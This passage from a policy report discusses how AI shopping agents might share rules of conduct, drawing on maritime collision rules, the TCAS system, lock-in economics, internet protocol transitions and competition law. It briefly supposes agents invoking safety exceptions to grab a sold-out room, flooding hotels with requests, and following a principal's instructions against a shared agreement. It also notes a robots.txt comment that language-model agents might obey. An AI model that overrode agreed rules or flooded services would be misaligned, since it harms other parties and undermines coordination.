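In principle, an agent could prove its identity with Visa's protocol, which uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, then sign in through Poppy and pay through one of the commerce protocols. Dina called Visa's protocol a rival to Poppy, but Visa joined Poppy as a design partner three days later, so it evidently sees room for both. Visa's protocol has a head start. By June 2026 Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay had joined it, and Visa had connected it to ChatGPT so that agents could buy from about 175 million merchants. That figure reflects how many merchants accept Visa's payments more than how many have decided how to treat agents.

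Google's protocol overlaps with Poppy more awkwardly, because it has its own discovery file and its own way of linking a customer's account, also based on OAuth. A shop that wants to admit every agent may have to publish and maintain both files. This is a nuisance for a large retailer but an obstacle for a small one, which will probably leave it to the company that runs its online shop.

That gives intermediaries such as Stripe and Shopify a lot of influence. The two companies have joined both Poppy and Visa's protocol, so they are likely to do well whichever one spreads. Shopify can also change the defaults for a great many merchants at once, as it did in July 2025 when it added a notice to their robots.txt files. The notice forbids "buy-for-me" agents and any other automated process that completes a payment without a final review step. It is written as a comment, which ordinary crawlers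 are designed to skip, though an agent built on a language model could read and follow it. Merchants can edit the file, but those who leave it unchanged have a policy on AI agents that Shopify wrote.

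## When one authority has to choose the rule: ships and aircraft

A shop can publish files for two rival commerce protocols and serve agents that use either, but two ships approaching each other need to follow the same rule. If one turns right and the other left, they steer into each other, so both captains need to have learned the rule before they meet. Governments eventually chose one rule for ships and another for aircraft, and both cases help show what a central authority could settle for AI agents.

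### How ships came to share one rule

Seafarers had customs for avoiding one another long before there were laws. The earliest definite rule of the road that *Two Hundred Years of the Collision Regulations* (1976) describes is in a signal book Admiral Lord Howe issued in June 1776. In the early 1800s, American courts based rules on what pilots normally did, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1981). For example, if two ships collided at night and only one carried a light, the courts generally blamed the unlit ship. Cities and states added local rules, which often contradicted one another.

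In Britain, Trinity House, the corporation responsible for lighthouses, published standard rules for ships in 1840. *The Colregs and the Princess Alice* describes two of them. Ships had to keep to the starboard (right-hand) side of rivers and narrow channels. When two ships met in open water, both had to turn to starboard under the "larboard helm rule". Parliament made these rules law in 1846.

The larboard helm rule worked for ships meeting bow to bow, but it could cause collisions between ships that would otherwise have missed each other. Two ships that are each a little to the other's right will pass safely if they hold course, but if both obey the rule and turn right, each turns into the other's path. Andy du Port quotes a complaint that the collision then served as proof that there had been a danger to avoid. The Board of Trade, the responsible government department, wrote new rules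 that covered steamships meeting head-on but left out crossing ships, apparently because it thought having no rule for them was safer than keeping the old one. A year later, at France's request, it added that a ship with another on its starboard side should give way.

Britain and France brought in matching rules in 1863 and sent copies to other seafaring countries. President Lincoln signed an American version in April 1864. In 1867 the British steamer *Scotia* collided with the American sailing ship *Berkshire*, which was showing a white light instead of the coloured ones the rules required. The US Supreme Court ruled against the *Berkshire*'s owners, holding that so many countries had adopted the rules on lights that they had become part of the general law of the sea. Two leading naval powers had agreed on a text, and it spread much as a de facto standard does, without a world authority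 imposing it. According to Harley's *The Collision Regulations 1972*, the 1863 code set the pattern for the modern regulations.

Formal agreement took much longer. *The International Marine Conference, Washington, 1889* records that delegates from 21 countries revised the rules between October and December of that year. The revision took effect only in July 1897. That January, according to Hansard, a member of the British Parliament asked which powers had still not agreed to it. The member also mentioned a public protest by the Merchant Service Guild, which represented working captains and officers and thought the new rules would lead to disasters. Another revision, in 1929, never took effect because governments didn't ratify it. Conferences in 1948 and 1960 made further changes, and a conference in London in 1972 produced the present International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at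 Sea, usually known as the Collision Regulations, which came into force in July 1977.

The United States, meanwhile, had kept separate rules for its inland waters, and by the mid-20th century it had three sets. On the high seas, a whistle blast meant that a ship was changing course, but on American inland waters it meant that the ship proposed to pass on a particular side, and the other ship had to answer. Congress merged the three sets in 1980, after an attempt in the 1960s met strong opposition.

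### How the rules give two equal ships different roles

Three rules cover most meetings between two powered ships in sight of each other. They are, as American Nautical Services' *COLREGS* summarises them:

| Situation | Who keeps clear | What the other ship does |
|---|---|---|
| One ship overtakes another | The overtaking ship | Holds its course and speed |
| The ships meet head-on | Both, by turning to starboard | The same |
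| The ships' paths cross | The ship that has the other on its starboard side | Holds its course and speed |

Under the head-on rule, both ships turn right, which moves them apart because they face opposite ways. Crossing ships need different instructions. Suppose two ships of equal speed, one heading north and the other west, will reach the same point in ten minutes. From the northbound ship, the other is 45 degrees to the right of the bow, while from the westbound ship, the other is 45 degrees to the left. Because the westbound ship is on its right, the northbound ship must give way, normally by turning right and passing behind.

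The crossing rule never picks both ships, or neither. Two ships are on course to collide if they are getting closer and each keeps seeing the other in the same direction. That happens only when both are moving sideways, relative to the line between them, at the same speed and in the same direction. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the ships' speeds, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ the angles at which they see each other, measured clockwise from each ship's own bow. Then

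*v*₁ sin *θ*₁ = −*v*₂ sin *θ*₂

The two sines have opposite signs, so if the first ship has the second on its right, the second has the first on its left. The exception is when one ship is directly ahead of the other, which makes both sines zero. The head-on and overtaking rules cover that case.

Each captain can work out who must give way without exchanging a message. This is even easier at night, because ships carry a red light on the left and a green one on the right, so the ship that must give way sees the other's red light. Pilots on the Great Lakes memorised this as a verse: "If to Starboard Red appear, 'Tis your duty to keep clear".

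Which of two ordinary powered ships gives way doesn't depend on their size, cargo or nationality. A ship will find others on its right about as often as on its left, so no shipping line has much reason to lobby for the opposite rule. The direction of approach thus settles the matter without consistently favouring anyone, as the coin toss does in the courtyard-room example.

Courtesy alone wouldn't solve the problem. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, while an American committee was unifying the inland rules, someone jokingly proposed that whenever two vessels met, each should stop and wait for the other to pass, which would leave both waiting forever. Two polite AI agents built on the same model could get stuck in the same way, each insisting that the other take the courtyard room.

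### Holding course, and when to stop holding it

The ship that gives way must act early and make a large change, so that the other can see what it is doing. The other ship, known as the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed, because a turn could cancel out the first ship's manoeuvre. If the first ship is clearly failing to act, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre to avoid a collision (IMO, *COLREG*). When the ships are so close that the first can no longer prevent a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must act too. The 1972 conference left the overtaking, head-on and crossing rules much as they were but changed the stand-on vessel's duties (U.S. Coast Guard, 1973).

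Under Rule 2, which *COLREG* (2026) reproduces, obeying the other rules doesn't excuse a captain who neglects the ordinary precautions of good seamanship. The rule also recognises that special circumstances "may make a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger." For example, when a third ship arrives, a captain might have to hold course for one ship and give way to another. Copying this exception for agents could be risky. A captain who breaks the rules has to justify it afterwards to a court, whereas an agent trained to serve its user might invoke the exception whenever a room was about to sell out.

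The division into give-way and stand-on vessels applies only when ships can see each other. In fog, when they have only radar, neither may hold its course and expect the other to move. The collision of the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* off Massachusetts in July 1956, which killed 51 people, shows why. The ships were watching each other on radar as they approached. The officers of the *Andrea Doria* thought the ships would pass right side to right side, and turned left to widen the gap. Those on the *Stockholm* expected to pass left side to left side, and turned right. Each turn made sense given what the officers believed, but a shared rule can't help if the parties disagree about which situation they are in.

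### Who enforces the rules, and how they change

National governments enforce the rules for preventing collisions at sea, and no international police force patrols the oceans for breaches. Under IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1972), governments undertake to give effect to the rules, and each does so mainly through its own law for ships that fly its flag. In Britain, a collision can lead to both criminal and civil liability, according to the *Shipping Law Handbook*. Owners can register their ships in countries that supervise them loosely, but countries whose ports the ships visit can inspect them and detain unsafe ones.

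After a collision, courts examine which ship broke which rule. Countries used to divide the losses in conflicting ways, and lawyers were already discussing a common approach at a congress in Antwerp in 1885, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume II*. Under a 1910 convention, each ship pays in proportion to its fault. American admiralty courts also treat the ship itself as the wrongdoer, as the U.S. Naval Institute (1938) explains. A claimant can therefore have the ship arrested in port even if its owner is on another continent. A hotel with a claim against a foreign developer usually has nothing comparable to seize, unless it required the agent to leave a deposit.

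Insurers also put pressure on shipowners, though less visibly. Shipowners insure against collision claims partly through mutual associations. Members pay for one another's accidents, so they have good reason to turn away a badly run ship. Many ports won't admit a ship without insurance.

Changing the rules has become much easier since the failure of 1929. The 1972 Convention uses tacit acceptance, which counts silence as consent. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority in the Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, and then in the IMO's Assembly. It takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the countries in the Convention object. IMO's *Amendments to the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* (1981) gave governments about six months to object, and the changes took effect a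 year after that deadline. The next four rounds of amendments, up to 2001, each took 18 months or two years from adoption to taking effect, compared with nearly five years for the Convention itself.

A country that objects to an amendment in time isn't bound by it, so in theory ships could end up following different rules. But a government that rejected a new crossing rule would put its own crews at risk. Allowing countries to opt out would be less safe for a rule against flooding, because they would gain by doing so.

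### Autonomous ships

In May 2026 the IMO adopted a voluntary safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, known as the MASS Code. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely controlled functions and took effect on 1 July.

The code keeps the existing rules on who gives way. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), an autonomous ship should comply with the Collision Regulations and has no privilege over conventional ships. Its navigation system should be able to take avoiding action that follows the regulations, and a person should be able to override the system. A human master is responsible at all times, though the master may work ashore if nobody is on board. The ship should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct its automated decisions.

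This is a sensible way to introduce machines among people, since other captains don't have to learn a second set of rules or work out whether a computer is steering. But the Collision Regulations rely on human judgement, in phrases such as "ordinary practice of seamen", and programmers have to turn that judgement into numbers. Suppose one company's software gives way at two miles, while another company's, on the stand-on vessel, concludes at three miles that the first ship isn't going to act. Both ships will manoeuvre, although each company could argue that its software follows the rules. The code requires testing, but its chapter on navigation sets no common distance.

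The IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036, the IMO's report of the meeting says. The IMO plans to learn from the voluntary code first, in an "experience-building phase". The working group ran out of time to discuss how that phase should work, so the IMO put the matter on the agenda for December 2026. Its committees began reviewing their rules for autonomous ships in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), so even on the present timetable a binding code will have taken 14 years. Shipping can wait because autonomous ships already have a give-way rule to follow, while agents competing for the courtyard room have no such rule.

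### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Aircraft have far less time than ships to avoid a collision, because two airliners flying straight at each other close the distance at about 30 kilometres a minute. Air traffic controllers normally keep them well apart, and a device called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) is a backup in case they fail. RTCA, an American standards body, wrote a detailed specification for TCAS, several companies build the device, and governments require airliners to carry it. Congress ordered its introduction in the United States in 1987. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, made such equipment a worldwide standard for large airliners from 2003.

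The device has to avoid sending both aircraft the same way. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, about once a second. A transponder's reply gives the aircraft's altitude, and the delay before it arrives gives the distance.
2. If a unit calculates that another aircraft will come dangerously close, it checks whether the other unit has already sent a choice of direction.
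3. If it has, the first unit selects the opposite direction. If it hasn't, the unit compares climbing with descending and selects whichever gives more separation.
4. The unit sends its choice to the other aircraft as a restriction. An aircraft that intends to pass above, for example, tells the other not to do so.
5. A recorded voice in the cockpit instructs the pilots to climb or descend.

One unit usually detects the danger slightly before the other, so it chooses first. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment, and the unit with the higher transponder address then reverses its choice. The country of registration assigns each transponder a unique 24-bit address. If units with addresses 500 and 900 both select "climb", the one with address 900 switches to "descend". A higher address does not mean lower status, and the crew that switches loses almost nothing.

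This exchange works reliably between units from different manufacturers because the specification covers both the message and the response to it. A unit that receives "don't pass above" must select a descent. A2A, by contrast, lets each maker decide how its agent responds to a valid message.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the planes' TCAS units coordinated the opposite arrangement, instructing the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

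The Boeing crew followed the device, while the Tupolev crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing what the devices had selected. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children.

The devices had correctly issued coordinated instructions, one to climb and the other to descend. If both crews had followed only the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision, but one crew followed its device and the other followed the controller.

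German investigators found that the international rules and the operators' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about what pilots should do in such a conflict. The same kind of conflict had already arisen in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their device's instruction to climb. About 100 people were injured.

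ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow the device's instructions even if they conflict with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against the device's instructions. Once a crew reports that it is following the device, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Engineers also improved the software to better reverse an instruction when the other aircraft isn't complying.

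A traveller who tells an agent to keep asking for a room is in much the same position as the controller. The instruction may be reasonable, but the traveller can't see what the two agents have just agreed. Whoever writes a rule for agents must therefore decide whether it outranks the principal's instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have to fit the rule into the documents that rank instructions for their own models. If only one of them did so, two agents could reach an agreement, and one could keep to it while the other followed its principal's instructions instead.

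### Which of the conditions agents meet

Central choice worked at sea partly because ships meet in so few ways. Three rules cover most encounters between two ships. In the air, TCAS reduces the pilots' decision to up or down. Some questions agents must settle are nearly as simple, such as who reconnects, how long a hold lasts, or which of two simultaneous requests goes first. A negotiation over price, breakfast and cancellation terms is more complicated, and an authority that tried to write rules for every turn would probably fail. However, designers could make more encounters simple, for example by adding a field for requesting a hold to A2A messages, which lack one.

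Agents' conduct is only partly visible. A hotel's log can show repeated requests but not a traveller's real budget, so a central rule against bluffing would depend on something the hotel cannot see, like a rule requiring ships in fog to respond to one another's lights. A requirement to keep 30 days of data for investigators, like the one in the MASS Code, would help in a serious dispute but would be excessive for every hotel booking.

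Agents are least likely to meet the condition of shared danger. A captain who ignores the crossing rule may drown, so most captains are careful even when they are unlikely to be caught. If two agents both insist on the courtyard room, both lose, so a published rule might hold there with little enforcement. An agent that floods a hotel with requests faces no comparable risk, so the authority would also need something like the courts' power to arrest a ship.

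The crossing rule also suggests a fair way to allocate the courtyard room, because it favours neither side in the long run. Each agent could send the hotel an encrypted number, then reveal it once both numbers had arrived. The first agent would get the room if the sum was even, and the second if it was odd. As long as at least one agent picked its number at random, each would have an equal chance. Comparing permanent addresses, as TCAS does, would be worse, since the same agent would lose every time and the loser gives up something of value. But the draw ignores how much each traveller needs the room, and a company could improve its odds by entering ten agents for one traveller.

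Agents have little established custom to codify. The firms agree in their documents that an agent needn't obey the other side's instructions, but they don't agree on bluffing or persistence. Even at sea, where seamen had centuries of custom and experience, Parliament enacted a dangerous rule, the larboard helm rule, in 1846, and it lasted until 1863. An authority choosing a rule for agents would know much less. It could limit the harm from a bad rule by making it voluntary at first and collecting reports on how it worked, as the IMO plans to do for autonomous ships. It could also use tacit acceptance, so that governments that failed to respond couldn't delay a correction.

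## How hard a settled convention is to change

An authority can correct a bad rule only if people adopt the correction, and each of them may prefer to wait for the others. Suppose 100 firms run agents that follow an old rule worth 5 to each firm, and a better rule would be worth 8. Under either rule, a firm also gains 0.1 for every firm that follows the same one, including itself. While all 100 keep the old rule, each gets 5 + 10 = 15. If they all switched together, each would get 8 + 10 = 18, but a firm that switched alone would get only 8 + 0.1 = 8.1.

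If *m* firms have already moved, the next one gets 5 + 0.1(100 − *m*) by staying and 8 + 0.1(*m* + 1) by moving.

| Firms that have moved | The next firm gets by staying | The next firm gets by moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 13 | 10.1 |
| 35 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 60 | 9 | 14.1 |
| 99 | 5.1 | 18 |

A firm does better by switching than by staying only if its switch brings the number of firms on the new rule above 35. Even then, the firms that have switched are worse off than they were at the start, because the network is now split. They don't get more than the original 15 until over 70 firms have switched. Economists call it lock-in when no member of a group gains by abandoning a rule on its own, although all would gain by abandoning it together.

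### What changes the threshold

A translator between the two rules lets firms keep some of the benefit of dealing with firms on the other rule. If it preserves half of that benefit, the threshold falls from 35 firms to 20. If it preserves 70%, the first firm to move gets 15.03, so it gains even if no other firm moves. But a translator also weakens the incentive for the last firms to move. Without one, the last firm on the old rule gains 12.9 by moving. With the 70% translator it gains about 6, so it would not move if updating its software cost 8.

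With versioning, a firm supports both rules and uses the new one with any other firm that supports it. If supporting both lowers a firm's payoff by 1, the first firm to do so drops from 15 to 14 instead of to 8.1.

Subsidies have to be large to work. The first firm needs 6.9 to cover its loss from switching, the second 6.7, and so on down to 0.1 for the 35th, for a total of 122.5. That is a good investment if the switch then earns the group 300 in every later period. A payment of 1 to each mover lowers the threshold only to 30 and achieves nothing if nobody has moved. The economist W. Brian Arthur made the same point in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), where he expected small inducements to individual drivers to fail once everybody kept to one side of the road.

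A mandate can change a convention without covering every firm. If a government can order 35 of 100 firms to switch, the other 65 will follow out of self-interest, much as whole populations followed committed minorities in the naming games.

### Do inferior standards really persist?

The example assumes that the new rule is better and that everybody knows it. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often groups get stuck with a worse rule in this way, and much of the argument has been about typewriter keyboards.

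David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that QWERTY became the standard keyboard because of timing. The metal arms of early typewriters jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession, and the QWERTY layout reduced the jams. Other typewriter designs soon avoided the problem, but touch typing had arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had it. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, whereas typists could not easily relearn one, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. David called the result "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments in which switching to a later layout, Dvorak, repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

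Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives a general model of lock-in, and Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces one of its examples. Technique A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Technique B starts at 4 but gains 3 with every ten. Each new adopter picks A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if the same people had chosen it.

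Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. They considered the experiments behind David's claim unreliable, and the ergonomic studies they cited gave Dvorak an advantage of only 2% to 6%. They later disputed Arthur's model too, arguing that if people can foresee that a technology will be better, its owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. An inferior standard should then survive only where replacing it would cost more than the improvement is worth, so keeping it is efficient.

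Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on the keyboard itself. Puffert, who is sympathetic to David, reports an expert estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, but accepts that the gain would not justify switching. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, also reject the idea that the layout was an accident. They report that typing a book by Mark Twain on an early Remington would have raised neighbouring metal arms in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. This explains why the inventors chose QWERTY, but not why people still use it on machines without metal arms. David's claim that history matters therefore survives, though the loss from keeping QWERTY is smaller than he thought.

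Britain's coal wagons are a stronger case for David's side. Railways used small, outdated wagons until the mid-20th century, although research Puffert cites found that modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The collieries owned many of the wagons, regulation protected the owners, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry.

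Laboratory evidence is divided. Hossain and Morgan ran 60 contests between a better and a worse trading platform, and their subjects never got stuck on the worse one, according to Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with groups of four students and got much the same result (*Platform Selection in the Lab*, 2014). They then raised one payoff, for a player who used the worse platform without a direct competitor there. In theory this shouldn't have mattered, because nobody would receive that payoff once the group had settled on one platform. But the better platform's share, which had been above 80%, fell below 30% in the final periods of one version. Giving the worse platform a head start also made the group less likely to leave it.

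These results suggest that lock-in depends heavily on circumstances, including how much a firm can earn by exploiting a gap in the market. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument relies on two conditions, foresight and a way to coordinate. The leading AI firms can coordinate far more easily than typists could, because there are few of them and they already sit on the same board. Foresight is much harder for them. By the time anyone learns which rule for allocating hotel rooms is better, thousands of booking systems may already depend on the worse one.

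### How the internet replaced its weaker protocols

The internet's early designers trusted one another and left out most security, so their successors have spent decades trying to add it. Bucknall and colleagues compare several attempts. HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. IPv6 provides many more addresses for computers than the older IPv4. DNSSEC lets a computer check that the address it receives for a domain name is genuine.

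| | Introduced | Use by October 2026 | What an early adopter gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | Widespread | Protection for its own visitors at once |
| IPv6 | 1998 | About 50% of internet users | Little, and it usually had to keep IPv4 as well |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Single-digit percentage | Little until other people checked its signatures |

Even the switch to HTTPS took a long time. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still didn't encrypt pages by default, and most smaller ones didn't offer encryption at all. A site needed a certificate, which cost money and was notoriously difficult to install, and its owner lost almost nothing by not having one. Network effects were a lesser obstacle, because browsers could read both kinds of page and a site that switched kept its visitors.

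Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with finally making HTTPS widespread. A service called Let's Encrypt made certificates free and easier to install, browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. IPv6 and DNSSEC have had no comparable combination of changes, and their early adopters had less to gain than those of HTTPS.

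Some rules of conduct for agents would spread widely, as HTTPS did, while others would struggle, as DNSSEC has. A hotel that starts ignoring repeated requests protects itself immediately, whatever other hotels do. An agent that starts naming its principal in a signed field gains nothing until hotels read the field, and a hotel gains little by reading it until many agents fill it in. Free software that both fills in and reads the field would help, as would a warning whenever an agent leaves it blank. A government could also require its own travel agents to use the field.

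### Two switches on a fixed day

The ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, replaced its original protocol, NCP, with TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP Transition Plan*, had told every organisation on the network to begin converting by January 1982. Under the plan, relay computers running both protocols would pass mail, files and logins between machines that had only one during the following year.

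Postel worried about overloading the relays, and he roughly estimated the load by multiplying the number of machines that had only NCP by the number that had only TCP/IP. If the network's 200 machines had split evenly between the two, the result would have been 10,000. He expected many machines to run both for a while, so his projected peak was 3,825. The plan also ended the relay service on the day of the switch, so nobody could treat it as a permanent alternative to converting.

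Some organisations still missed the deadline. According to a history by Hochschule Offenburg, a German university, they had to explain themselves to the people running the transition and usually got extra time. Machines that hadn't converted by the spring lost their connection. The managers could insist on the switch because the US Defense Department paid for the network and had made TCP/IP its standard. The network also had only about 250 machines, and the managers could disconnect any of them.

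Sweden changed from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. According to The Local, the cars still on the road stopped at 4.45 a.m., crossed slowly to the other side, and stopped again until the radio announced the change at 5 a.m. The authorities had banned all non-essential traffic from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m., and for longer in Stockholm and Malmö. Drivers could not switch a few at a time, because a road where some have switched is more dangerous than one where none have. The report *Sweden changes to right-hand driving* concluded from experiments that training people beforehand could do more harm than good.

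Sweden's switch to driving on the right required a state that could impose the rule on every driver and pay most of the cost. It also required politicians willing to defy public opinion, because almost 83% of voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum. Popular Science reports that 57% of Swedes approved of the switch afterwards. Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967 but later rose again. Other traffic rules changed at the same time, so the fall is poor evidence that driving on the right was safer.

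Nobody has comparable authority over agents from competing firms. The AAIF can publish a date for a new version, but it can't disconnect a company that ignores it. A large shop could block that company on its own site, and a government could block it within its borders. But agents, unlike drivers, can exchange messages before they have to act. A hotel could state on its card that it uses version 2 of a give-way rule, and each traveller's agent could then apply that version there and version 1 elsewhere. A fixed day for the change would be necessary only where agents have to act before they can agree on a version, or where supporting both versions is too expensive.

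### What MCP and A2A have already had to keep

MCP ran into a compatibility problem within its first year. A restricted server has to identify an agent's software before that software can request access. In March 2025 the MCP specification relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which has the software register with each server when it first connects. This left much of the work to the servers' developers, who often lacked the expertise to do it safely. A study that Bucknall and colleagues cite found a flaw in 96.6% of the servers it tested.

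The November 2025 specification therefore moved to Client ID Metadata Documents, in which a developer publishes a description of its software at a web address where servers can look it up. But the specification kept the older, weaker method as a fallback so that existing software would keep working. Bucknall and colleagues report no announced end date for the fallback, whereas the ARPANET's relays had one. A developer whose server still works has little reason to switch quickly.

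A second case arose in April 2026, when the firm OX Security reported a weakness in how applications start MCP servers on a user's own computer. One proposed remedy would have stopped every existing server of that type from starting until its developer had updated it. Anthropic replied that the protocol was working as designed and that application developers were responsible for the safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues point out that such remedies become more disruptive as more people use a protocol, though they don't claim that disruption decided this case.

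A2A's maintainers made bolder changes in version 1.0, renaming the basic operations and task states and changing how software recognises the parts of a message. The task state "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", for example, so a program written for the old version may not understand the new one. To ease the change, the maintainers gave their official software a mode that also handles version 0.3. Even so, Ghumare warns developers to expect a mixture of versions during the transition. The project has to keep software in six programming languages up to date, and the official JavaScript software reached 1.0 only on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final.

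The maintainers could make this change partly because A2A was less than a year old. Renaming is also easy to automate, because "working" means the same thing in both versions. Software could replace "earliest request wins" with "longest stay wins" too, but that would give the courtyard room to someone else.

### Formats, trained habits and governance

AI agents may escape lock-in more easily than typists or railways, because developers can retrain them and they can translate between formats. A language model can often make sense of a message in an unfamiliar format. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic approach, the Agent Network Protocol, in which two agents first negotiate how they will communicate, including what their inputs and outputs mean, what each has authority to do, and what happens if something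 fails. Du and colleagues consider the protocol immature, and the agents still need a shared language for the negotiation. But if a translator can preserve 70% of the value of a common format, as in the 100-firm example, lock-in to formats may be weak.

Trained habits should also be easier to change in agents than in David's story. Each typist had to relearn the keyboard separately, but a developer can update every copy of an agent at once, and AI companies already replace their models every few months. If one developer supplied the agents of 35 of the 100 firms, a single update could be enough to make the rest better off following. That developer could also move everybody to a worse rule if the rule suited its own customers.

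Cheap retraining doesn't help when some firms prefer the old rule. Suppose half the firms have very fast infrastructure, so that the old rule, "earliest request wins", is worth 9 to them and the new one, "longest stay wins", is worth 8. If the other half switch, each fast firm gets 14 by staying with the old rule and would get 13.1 by switching too, so it stays. Each firm that switched gets 13 and would get only 10.1 by going back. The firms are now stuck with two rules, and all of them are worse off than when all 100 followed the old one. Railways ended up in a similar position, and Australia still has three regional track gauges.

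Translation and retraining help even less with changing who governs a convention. Although an agent can support two message formats, two rival groups can't both have the final say over MCP. Changing who decides also requires the consent of people who would lose power, such as the AAIF members that hold vetoes. The coal wagons disappeared only once their ownership had changed, which suggests that governance lock-in can prolong technical lock-in. The IETF's participants did take power away from a board in 1992, but only through an open revolt. It would be easier to set end dates while few people depend on an arrangement, as the AAIF did for its vetoes.

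## When agreement between rivals breaks competition law

The 100 firms that were stuck with an old rule could all gain by agreeing to switch on the same day. But if they compete with one another, competition law limits what they can agree on. The law can't ban every agreement between rivals, because a message format is of little use if only one company uses it. But companies can also use a shared standard to fix prices or shut out a competitor, and courts and regulators have caught several doing so.

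### Why rivals may write standards together

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without studying their effects, because they hardly ever benefit customers. Price-fixing is the main example. Courts judge most other agreements, including most standards, under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as products that work together. Price-fixing can lead to ten years in prison, and victims of any illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

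Congress gave standards organisations extra protection in 2004. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their work on standards, under the U.S. Code's *Rule of reason standard*. An organisation that notifies the authorities of this work also limits its liability to single damages. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Department of Justice, notes that the protection doesn't cover participating companies. The law defines a standards organisation by its procedures, which must include openness, a balance of interests, appeals and consensus. The IETF has a good claim to meet that definition, but the AAIF's claim is weaker, partly because it caps the number of platinum seats.

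The EU prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, unless they bring enough benefits and customers get a fair share of them. The European Commission's guidelines give companies a fairly safe route. As Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* explains, an agreement on a standard normally raises no problem if it meets four conditions:

- anyone can take part in writing the standard;
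- the procedure for adopting it is transparent;
- nobody has to comply with it;
- anyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

An agreement that fails one of these tests may still be lawful, but the Commission will look at its effects. The 2023 guidelines are also more flexible about restricting participation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines*. For example, a small group can sometimes start the work if other competitors can get involved at the main stages.

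MCP and A2A do well on the last two conditions, since anyone can use them for free and nobody is required to use them. Rules of conduct fit these conditions less well. A rule against flooding, for example, achieves little unless most agents follow it, but the EU's safest route requires compliance to be voluntary.

The Commission has dealt with a similar problem in sustainability standards, such as a promise to use less packaging. According to A&O Shearman's *Revised EU rules on horizontal cooperation agreements*, companies can bind themselves to such a standard if it meets several conditions, including that the procedure is open to all, outsiders don't have to comply, and participants stay free to do better than the standard requires. Most rules for agents probably wouldn't count as sustainability standards, but whoever writes them could sensibly follow the same pattern.

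### Three standards that went wrong

In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which for decades had dominated the market for a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel's version did so after a short delay. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which 46 states had adopted.

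He and the committee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay met the code. The chairman then wrote the reply, which suggested that such a device was unsafe, and an ASME employee signed it without checking. The reasoning was poor, because mounting the device a little higher could allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. Hydrolevel later sold everything except its lawsuit for salvage value.

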